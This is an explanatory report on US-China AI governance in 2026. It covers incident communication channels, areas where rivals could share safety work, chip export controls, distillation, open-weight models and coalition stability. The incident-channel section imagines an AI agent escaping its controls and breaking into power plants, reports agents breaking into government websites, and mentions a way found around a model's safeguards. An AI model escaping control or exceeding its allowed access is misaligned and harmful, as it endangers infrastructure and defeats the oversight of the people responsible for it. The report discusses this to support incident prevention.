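The United States repeatedly rejected global governance of AI in 2026. Kratsios did so in New Delhi in February. On 22 September, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance" and that countries should make their own laws, according to Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026).

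VOA reports that Trump repeated his opposition at the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November. His treasury secretary said Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but the written statements from their talks do not mention this.

Cihon and colleagues noted in 2020 that states with a technological lead had broadly opposed a ban on autonomous weapons and a convention on cyberwarfare. The American position fits this pattern. Trump says the United States leads China in AI "by a lot", so he would expect a global limit to hurt his own country the most.

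China supports global AI governance through the UN. In July, Xi called for common rules and technical standards under UN leadership (Jadama, *Chinese President Unveils 4-point Vision For AI Development, Global Governance*, 2026). In September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026).

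The World Internet Conference report suggests what a UN-centred system might look like, though it is not official policy. It proposes a platform, mandated by the General Assembly, that would set standards, oversee how countries apply them and gradually bind its members through conventions. It also suggests joint emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting the use of a model.

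But China's support for the UN does not imply support for the MIRI agreement. Developing countries hold a majority in the General Assembly, where each state has one vote, whereas MIRI's Council would give Washington a veto over Chinese research. The report also criticises export controls and "technological blockades", while the MIRI agreement relies on denying chips to outsiders. None of these Chinese statements offers foreign inspectors access to a data centre in China. Beijing risks little by supporting global rules while Washington refuses them, so its support will remain largely untested until an American government offers to negotiate.

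Cihon and colleagues warned that the underlying problem "may not be structural, but geopolitical", and the American refusal supports this. A single global body would be unattainable under the current administration even with a better charter. Smaller agreements have a better chance. Xinhua reported that Amodei proposed at the Security Council starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

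## The case for limited cooperation that continues under rivalry

Some researchers and officials think narrow agreements are about as much as the United States and China can manage, and are worth having even if they don't lead to a global body. The two countries would keep competing over chips, models and military AI, and cooperate on only a few things, such as warning each other of accidents. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, makes this case in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

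The view combines two claims. The first is that rivals can share these functions because both gain and neither gives up an advantage. The second is that the functions would survive a quarrel because they need no common data centre, hardly any money, and only enough trust to read a message. The first claim has reasonable support. The second is weaker, because a government that wants to show anger loses little by ending such a small arrangement.

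### What the two governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue ended after the American administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how Washington had staffed it.

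In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold a new dialogue on AI between their governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Before the two leaders' next meeting, both countries signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies at a G20 ministerial in Chapel Hill, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

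The main agreement came at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington in September, when the two governments established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Their published texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word. One difference is that the American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses AI, although the White House said both sides had agreed on the new name. The two governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

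Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave more detail on the plan in a speech on 10 November. He expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He also confirmed that they would alert each other directly to serious incidents, and said that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

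Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that some minimal guardrails would be a good thing. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ: Μιλήσαμε με τον Σι για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

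The next day Bessent told CNBC about the unwritten understanding that humans must take part in military decisions. The Chinese account in Global Times doesn't mention it, so it rests on Bessent's word. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* first quotes him as saying the understanding covers "any military decisions", and later that "no major military operation" would start without a human. Under the second version, an officer could approve an attack and leave AI to choose every target. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it.

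It is also unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session in November, as promised in the September texts. Bessent had said only that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. On the day of that meeting, the two sides still had to settle the details of the incident channel. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* said these details were expected within days.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend and that the two will meet (AiF, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). It would be their fourth meeting since May. The summit is unlikely to produce common AI rules, because the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The two presidents may also be busy with trade, since their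 truce expires on 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### How an incident channel works

Suppose an AI agent run by an American company escapes its controls and starts breaking into computers at Chinese power plants. The company informs an American agency, whose engineers work out what the agent is doing. A duty officer then sends Beijing a short notice covering when the break-ins began, which systems are at risk, how to recognise the agent and what the company is doing to stop it. A Chinese duty officer confirms receipt and passes the notice to engineers, who compare it with their own records.

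Without the notice, the Chinese engineers would see only an attack from American servers. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that governments could easily mistake such incidents for deliberate escalation. OpenAI's agents have already caused milder incidents, breaking into an Australian government portal and several American government websites, according to Veja.

A notice that an incident was an accident is useful only if the other side can check it, because an attacker could send the same notice. Suppose that of 100 apparent attacks, 30 are real and 70 are accidents, and that the responsible government calls the incident an accident nine times out of ten in either case. The recipient gets 63 true notices and 27 false ones, and learns nothing from them, since the chance of an attack is still 30%. But if the notices include technical details that expose four out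 of five of the false ones, only about five false notices go undetected, and the chance that an accepted notice conceals an attack falls to about 8%.

In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, propose a voluntary channel that carries only facts. They think it is feasible partly because both governments have grown more worried about frontier AI. China's 2025 emergency plan, for example, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

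The channel needs named contacts who understand AI. The existing Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, and the general hotlines have no AI specialists. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with AI developers. China's foreign ministry could run the other end with the country's internet regulator. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because governments are especially likely to cut military contacts in a dispute. Neither government has announced who will send or receive the warnings.

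Both sides also need the same definition of an incident. Elmgren and Koh limit it to a distinct event in which an AI system endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. According to Stan, the American proposal before the September summit covered incidents that amount to national security threats. A medical AI that failed in hundreds of hospitals would trigger a warning under the first definition but perhaps not the second, while a stolen model that nobody had yet used might trigger one only under the second. The September agreement contains no definition, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it's unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

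Elmgren and Koh would leave deliberate attacks by states to other channels. This is sensible in principle but difficult in the first hours of a crisis, when the recipient most wants to know whether the incident was deliberate. Duty officers would have to send facts before anyone had determined whether it was, and their superiors would have to let them.

Regular use would reveal practical problems before an emergency. Officials could exchange minor reports every month and occasionally run a drill with an invented accident. They would find out whether the translations were clear, whether anyone answered at night and whether companies had told their own governments in time. Company reporting is a weak point because both countries' domestic systems for reporting AI incidents are underdeveloped. Neither government is known to have scheduled a test.

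Above all, the channel must stay open when relations are bad. American calls to Beijing went unanswered after the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and the 2001 collision of two military aircraft. Military talks on safety at sea stopped in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. Godek and Elmgren nevertheless use those talks as the model for a standing AI dialogue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They argue that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see a benefit.

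The AI channel's place in the bureaucracy will affect how well it survives. Elmgren and Koh say it may make most sense to house it within or next to the new dialogue. That would give it staff and attention, but a minister who suspended the dialogue might suspend the channel too. Two duty offices with a written instruction to keep answering during a dispute would be safer. So far, only the agreement to have a channel is known to exist.

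### Which technical work rivals can share

Warnings are one of several functions that rivals might share. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined four kinds of safety work and asked what a government might fear from each:

- The work might make the most advanced AI more capable everywhere.
- It might help the rival more than it helps the government's own side.
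- It might reveal secrets about other sensitive technology.
- It might give the rival an opening for sabotage or misuse.

| Area | Difficulty | Main worry | A safer way to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods of verification | Lower | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or a partner plants a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Check only agreed facts, and develop the tools in public |
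| Shared protocols, such as incident standards | Lower | One side shapes the rules to suit its companies | Write down what both sides already know |
| Shared infrastructure | Higher | A partner uses common computers for other purposes or tampers with them | Share general testing software |
| Methods of testing models | Higher | The methods improve a rival's models or reveal military secrets | Test for false or biased answers |

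Verification suits limited cooperation between rivals because it usually confirms a claim one side has already made. A government can prove how much computing power a training run used without showing anyone how to build a better model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with cameras of a fixed resolution. The main danger is a hidden flaw in a jointly built tool, so they suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find mistakes.

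Testing is riskier because evaluators try to find out the most a model can do, and officials who share a new technique for doing this may accidentally help a rival improve its models. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" began as a simple way to get better answers, and developers then built it into their products. A good test for cyberattacks or biological weapons may also reveal what the tester knows about its own weaknesses or about weapons.

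Under Bessent's plan to exchange good practice on testing, officials could compare when companies test models and who sees the results. That would amount to writing protocols, which is among the easier kinds of cooperation. Exchanging the tests themselves would be much more delicate. The plan is therefore more likely to last if it stays general, though each side would then learn less from it.

Bucknall and colleagues reached these rankings by argument and did not measure how much any past project had helped a rival. They also did not study which areas would bring the largest benefits or which would survive a breakdown. All 22 authors worked at Western institutions, and a Chinese group might worry more about inspectors in data centres.

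Their terms do, however, help show what would survive a breakdown. They distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they carry out a task together. A common definition of an AI incident is coordination, and both countries could keep using it for years after their last meeting. A shared research cluster is collaboration and, like the imagined data centre in Corvia, could no longer link the rivals after a break. An incident channel falls in between, because it needs no shared equipment beyond a line but does need someone to answer at each end. Standards and published verification tools are therefore the most likely to survive. The channel would be more useful during a crisis but is easier to lose.

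### The bodies that could do this work

The UN has the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel can assess evidence and publish reports, which every state, including China, can discuss at the Dialogue. Neither body can issue orders to a company or inspect a data centre.

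Researchers mostly work from published evidence, so they can keep producing a shared scientific account of AI while their governments quarrel. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, contributed to the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* of May 2024, which Bucknall and colleagues cite as an encouraging example. They warn that political pressure could distort such reports. Annual reports would also be too slow to help in an emergency, such as an AI agent breaking into power plants.

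The main group for testing is the international network of government AI safety institutes, which began work in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Seven of them have since signed the Pax Silica Declaration. China was not a founding member, so the network started as a partial body that roughly followed existing alignments. Even so, its members ran a pilot test with software that the British institute and a Singaporean foundation built, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

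Admitting China would make the network global, but it would also bring the difficulties that Bucknall and colleagues describe. Members would probably share less about dangerous abilities if Chinese officials took part. The network might do better to keep its sensitive tests to itself and agree on general standards with a Chinese body. One candidate is the China AI Safety & Development Association, which MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites. The association would need authority to speak for the Chinese government, or at least direct contact with the regulator.

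Informal links already exist between researchers. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American AI safety work has no foreign co-author. These contacts could help with published verification methods, but they can't replace a warning channel, because a professor who learns of an accident has no authority to tell the other government about it.

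A direct line between Washington and Beijing is better for warnings than any of these bodies. Elmgren and Koh prefer two parties because each additional member brings its own politics. But an accident could harm countries that don't receive the warning. Once their exchange worked, the two powers could agree to pass urgent notices on to others, perhaps through the UN.

### Symbolism and cover for racing

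Critics have good reason to suspect much of this is symbolic. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports that earlier talks turned into exchanges of grievances or ended over unrelated disputes. The two governments also use the same words to describe their wider relationship but mean different things by them. Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) calls the result of their May summit "a mutually useful ambiguity" in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

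China and the United States may also want different things from the AI dialogue. In the 2024 Geneva talks, China seemed to treat AI as one pillar of a better relationship, while the Americans saw a specialised discussion of security and technology, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. If Beijing still thinks this way, it will have a reason to suspend the dialogue whenever it wants to show that the relationship has worsened. Trump treats the relationship as a personal one, and told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Both attitudes help while the presidents get on, but neither gives junior officials a reason to keep answering messages after the presidents fall out.

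The events of November are modest evidence that this cooperation is more than symbolic. Two Chinese ministries objected to the American chip rule of 16 November, but Xi still met Trump three days later. That same week the two navies held talks in Shanghai on avoiding accidents and agreed on topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Both governments can evidently keep a chip dispute separate from safety work. But this was an easy test, because both presidents wanted a friendly summit and the chip rule fell well short of broad sanctions.

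Progress on details has been slower. The two militaries still haven't finished a memorandum on preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagree about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The AI channel could stall in the same way, with both governments agreeing to it in principle but nobody answering calls.

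A more serious objection is that limited cooperation may make racing easier. Leaders could tell worried voters that a hotline has dealt with the danger, and then refuse binding limits on AI development. Companies might also take more risks if they expected governments to contain the accidents. Suppose there are ten serious cross-border incidents a year, and each has a 2% chance of being mistaken for an attack. A hotline that halves this chance cuts the expected number of mistakes from 0.2 a year to 0.1. But if it also encouraged enough racing to double the number of incidents, the expected number of mistakes would return to 0.2, and the incidents themselves would do twice as much damage.

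The channel alone seems unlikely to cause a doubling, because both countries were already racing without it. Trump refused global limits before the channel existed, so it has not yet displaced a treaty that Washington would otherwise have signed. In the interview announcing the military understanding, Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

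The objection would be stronger if a future American government were willing to negotiate limits, because officials could offer the channel as a substitute and its existence might weaken the case for anything stronger. But the channel could also help negotiations, because months of exchanged reports would show the American and Chinese governments how often AI systems escape control and whether the other side tells the truth about it. For that to happen, both would have to report bad news regularly. A good early sign would be a notice from either government about an accident that embarrassed it.

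## Which parts of AI can be divided between blocs

Washington and Beijing can punish a country for joining both groups only if they can cut it off from chips, models or research. According to a commentary in Caixin Global, hardware will divide into two systems because governments can count chips and stop them at a border, while model capabilities will keep spreading through downloads and imitation. This is roughly right for now, but more hardware gets past controls than the commentary suggests, and model capabilities keep spreading largely because a few Chinese companies give their models away.

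### Minerals and chips

China has the advantage at the start of the supply chain. It refines most of the world's rare earths and nearly all its gallium, and its government can refuse export licences. Refusals hurt buyers quickly, but the effect weakens over time because the quantities needed are often small enough to smuggle through third countries, and high prices encourage others to build refineries. New refineries take years to build, and Pax Silica is partly an attempt to shorten that time.

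The United States and its allies have the advantage in chips. The main parts of an advanced AI chip are a logic die, which does the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies the data. Both depend on chokepoints, production steps that so few companies can perform that those companies' governments can block access to them. TSMC makes most of the leading logic dies using ASML's machines, and three companies in South Korea and the United States make nearly all the HBM.

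Export controls work by requiring a licence, which the US Department of Commerce can refuse for a finished chip, the memory that goes into it or the machines that make it. The department also claims authority over many foreign products that rely on American technology. Controls on machines are the hardest to evade. A smuggler can hide chips in a shipment of servers, but an EUV machine is as big as a bus and needs ASML's engineers to keep it running.

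SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines to print fine circuits in several passes, and many of its chips come out faulty. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) estimates how far this holds back Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. The figures on faulty chips come from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, as cited in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*.

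| Estimate for 2026 | China | United States and Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million (Huawei) | 5.9 million (Nvidia) |
| Computing power of those chips, in H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 113 million (SMIC) | 224 million (TSMC) |
| Share of 7-nanometre chips that work | 26% (SMIC) | 90% (TSMC) |

Even China's chip production depends on foreign parts. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips use memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output of computing power could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, when Nvidia should have 11 times as much usable memory and get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte.

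Huawei's chips do better when they only have to run finished models. On 1 December the Chinese developer DeepSeek published figures from its live service on the Ascend 950DT, one of Huawei's newest chips. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* reports that each chip brought in about 118 yuan an hour, 37% as much as an unnamed competing chip. HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入* reports that people in the industry take the competitor to be Nvidia's B200 or GB200. Epoch assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's similar B300 about $40,000. At those prices, Huawei's chip would bring in roughly three-quarters as much as Nvidia's per dollar spent on chips, before electricity.

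That makes Huawei's 950DT a tolerable substitute when models are answering customers' questions, but less suitable for training them. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the chips in Inner Mongolia but has no plans to train models on them, according to TechNode (2026). The order would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### Data centres

On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI published a comparison of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch estimated that Horinger has about 113,000 Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, which has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that Epoch counted and measured cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much electricity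 the site could use, and then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales.

Chips, not electricity, limit the Chinese site at Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100-equivalents there by early 2028. Epoch AI expects Meta's planned Hyperion, the largest American site, to have 3.7 million by then, so Horinger would have less than 4% of its capacity.

Chinese companies can also use data centres abroad. In 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which American rules then allowed, according to Finance.ua's *Китайские технологические гиганты переносят обучение ИИ-моделям за границу*, which summarises a Financial Times report. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access gives China the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, more than Huawei will produce this year. It expects this to reach 2.8 million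 by the end of 2027, about a third of the 8.8 million available to China, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Washington could in principle cut off remote access, but the chips already in China would keep working.

An operator can close a customer's account in minutes, but only if it knows who the customer is. A Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary or a middleman, and customs officers have nothing to inspect because no goods cross a border. ChinaTalk argues that Washington needs a scheme for identifying cloud customers just to enforce its existing rules. The American rule of 16 November 2026 covers data centres anywhere that serve Chinese companies above a set limit, so the October forecast of 2.8 million may be too high.

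Physical shipments also evade controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Governments also change what they block. Since January 2026 Washington has considered licences to export Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip than any Huawei makes, to China. None of the chips had arrived by the spring, although Nvidia had orders, according to Tom's Hardware. American regulators required buyers to use the chips inside China, but Beijing had told its companies to keep Nvidia hardware for operations abroad. Beijing has also told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to a Reuters report that Heffernan cites. Both governments are thus separating the hardware used in each country, and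 either could stop. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than its own factories could supply before 2028 or 2029.

### Closed models and the June ban

A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls, so the developer can cut users off at once. The US government tested this in June 2026.

The order of 12 June barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that it covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

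The order gave no details of the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. It objected that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

Washington agreed to let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again from 28 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026). In return, the company promised to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. A week later, Mythos was still available only to selected American organisations.

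A government can therefore cut the whole world off from a closed model in one evening, and foreign customers can do nothing about it. But this ban affected Americans as much as foreigners, which made it hard to sustain. A company that verified its users' nationality in advance could obey a narrower order for much longer, so the next ban may be easier to sustain.

### Distillation

Cutting off access doesn't take back the answers a model has already given. On 8 September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of training their own models on such answers, a practice called distillation. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes millions of exchanges since late 2024, often through intermediaries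 that hid who was asking. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew. They also accuse Moonshot of using a significant amount of Fable 5's output to train Kimi K3, which came out in mid-July.

The next day, China's commerce ministry called the accusation baseless. It said that distillation is a neutral technique developers everywhere use and that American companies distil Chinese models too, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (National Law Review, 2026) prints the full reply. China's embassy in Washington called the advisory a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*).

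The ministry defends distillation but rejects the charge, so the dispute is about scale and permission. The Americans have some independent support on scale. The Standard's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found that distillation had moved from laboratories into ordinary industrial use. In one case, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. As for permission, distillation isn't illegal in itself, but it can break the terms that users accept.

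The agencies' specific claims are less reliable than the general one. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August. The claim about Fable 5 and Kimi K3 may well be true, but it needs better evidence than the agencies' document.

American developers can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts, though this has drawbacks. Anthropic added code to its programming tool, Claude Code, to detect users in China or linked to Chinese laboratories. After a developer found the code, Alibaba banned its staff from using the tool, and Anthropic said it would remove the code, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*.

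Distillation is also limited because it needs an existing teacher model to learn from. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. American companies could exploit this dependence by offering their best models only to trusted customers, but they would lose most of their market.

### Open weights

The developer of an open-weight model cannot cut off access once people have downloaded it. The developer can delete the original and change the licence for later users, but copies remain on other websites and private disks. Users can also alter their copies and remove the safeguards. A government that wanted to recall the model would have to find every copy in every country.

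Open weights still leave some countries at a disadvantage. A country needs chips to run the models, and a downloaded model doesn't improve unless someone trains it further. Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven on average, according to Epoch AI. A country that relied on Chinese open models would start about that far behind, and fall further behind if new releases stopped.

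The supply of new open language models now depends heavily on Beijing. Chinese laboratories provide practically all of the world's up-to-date open models, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), citing three unnamed sources, reported that China's commerce ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai in the summer of 2026 about limiting foreign access to Chinese models. The limits might cover both closed and open models, and might apply only to future ones. Officials also considered treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences.

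The ministry had not settled the scope or the timing. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had suggested three tiers. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to notify the authorities, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay unpublished or inside China. Despite the talks, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights soon after the model's July release.

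Chinese officials have a reason to hesitate before banning open models, which have won Chinese companies users around the world. But they also worry about what models like Mythos can do to computer networks, and a Chinese model with the same abilities would be just as dangerous in foreign hands.

### Research

Anyone can read a published paper, so governments can't divide research as they divide chips. But they can use visas, grants and investigations to discourage people from working together. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) measures how far American and Chinese researchers have moved apart.

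The study used 1,992,760 AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 from OpenAlex, an open database, and another 1.2 million papers that cite them. For each year it counted the joint papers and the citations between every pair of countries. Raw counts are misleading because some countries publish far more than others. In 2021 French researchers wrote 198 papers with Italians and 52 with Tunisians, but the papers with France made up 5% of Italy's international papers and 15% of Tunisia's.

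Gallo and colleagues therefore generated 500 random networks for each year. In these, every country kept its number of partners and its total of joint papers or citations, on average, but the links between particular countries were random. The distance between two countries is then a z-score:

z = (actual number − average number in the random networks) / standard deviation in the random networks

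Suppose the random networks give two countries 1,000 joint papers on average, with a standard deviation of 200. If their researchers actually wrote 800, the z-score is −1. Gallo and colleagues treat a tie as significant if its z-score is above 2.

Between 2017 and 2021 the United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17, mostly neighbours and old partners such as Pakistan. The two countries had no significant tie with each other, and the scores between them had fallen since 2000 for both joint papers and citations. The number of joint papers was still rising, but more slowly than the growth of research in the two countries would predict.

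France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both the United States and China between 2000 and 2021. Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China, while India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan did the opposite. India, Singapore and South Korea have since joined Pax Silica, so a country's research partners are a poor guide to its choice of bloc. Two other ways of generating the random networks gave similar results, although one added Australia to the countries that bridge the two powers.

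The study's AI papers end in 2021, before the broad US chip controls of October 2022 and before ChatGPT. The study also can't cover what companies keep secret, which now includes much of the work on frontier models. Secret research is easier to divide between blocs, though employees can take what they know with them when they change jobs.

### Technical standards

A split in hardware could also divide software. Most AI developers program Nvidia's chips through its CUDA software, and moving to Huawei's chips has meant rewriting a lot of code. If each bloc wrote software for its own chips, its models and tools might run badly on the other's.

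DeepSeek is making it less likely that Nvidia and Huawei chips will split AI software in two. It has published a version of its software for matrix calculations, the main arithmetic in AI, that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips and accepts the same commands as the Nvidia version. In some conditions it reaches 99.8% of the chip's theoretical speed, according to Mynavi News' *DeepSeek、Huawei Ascend向けAI基盤をオープンソース化。NVIDIA CUDA依存低減へ* (2026). Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* reports that the program DeepSeek released in December for running its models supports both Nvidia and Huawei chips. This also reduces China's dependence on Nvidia.

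No single country controls standards for testing models or reporting incidents. Pax Silica and WAICO could each write their own, and a company selling in both markets would have to meet both. That would be inconvenient, but either side could still read and copy the other's published standards.

### What would overturn the split

The United States and China don't yet have separate hardware systems. The Institute for Progress expects American-designed chips to provide about 65% of the computing power available to China in 2027. Broad sanctions would hurt China's ability to train new models long before they affected the models it already runs. They would also hurt the United States, though probably less. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in the chip supply as the United States is.

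If China succeeded in advanced lithography, the United States would lose its most important chokepoint. Caixin Global points out that this would deepen the hardware split, because China would have a complete system of its own. It would also weaken Washington's hold over other countries, which could buy Chinese chips if the United States refused them a licence. Epoch doesn't expect Chinese lithography machines this advanced before 2030. A less advanced Chinese machine, announced in 2023, has never gone into use, according to a report that Heffernan cites. China would also need better memory and far fewer faulty chips.

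Open releases could end much sooner, since that would take only an order from Beijing. An early sign would be a laboratory such as DeepSeek or Moonshot keeping its best model closed, although Alibaba has already done this once, apparently for commercial reasons. Existing open models would keep working, but if they were seven months behind the frontier when releases stopped, they would be about 19 months behind a year later. Unless American or European companies published comparable models, other countries would have to get frontier AI through accounts that Washington or Beijing could close.

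## How many coalitions are stable: three formal models

Even if governments can divide chips and closed models between blocs, it is unclear how many blocs would last. Formal models show which groupings hold together under given assumptions. The three best known come from work on psychology, war and pollution rather than AI, and their results differ.

### Structural balance

In the 1940s the psychologist Fritz Heider proposed that people are uneasy when their likes and dislikes don't fit together, for example when two of their friends dislike each other. Cartwright and Harary (1956), in *Structural Balance*, turned this into a mathematical rule for groups of any size. To apply it to states, we label each pair friendly or hostile. A triangle of three states is balanced if it has zero or two hostile pairs.

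If every triangle is balanced, there can be at most two camps. Any state and its friends form one camp, and its enemies form the other. Any two of its friends must be friends with each other, because otherwise their triangle with it would have one hostile tie. Any two of its enemies must also be friends, because otherwise their triangle with it would have three. A friend and an enemy of the state must be hostile to each other. If the state has no enemies, everyone is in one camp.

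James Davis relaxed the rule in 1967 by proposing that three mutual enemies also count as balanced. *Reflections on Studying Signed Networks* recounts that he did so after noticing that some human groups split into more than two hostile parts. Under his version, two enemies of the same state no longer have to be friends, so there can be any number of camps.

| Hostile ties in the triangle | Example | Original rule | Davis's rule |
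|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Three friends | Balanced | Balanced |
| 1 | Two rivals with a common friend | Unbalanced | Unbalanced |
| 2 | Two friends with a common enemy | Balanced | Balanced |
| 3 | Three mutual enemies | Unbalanced | Balanced |

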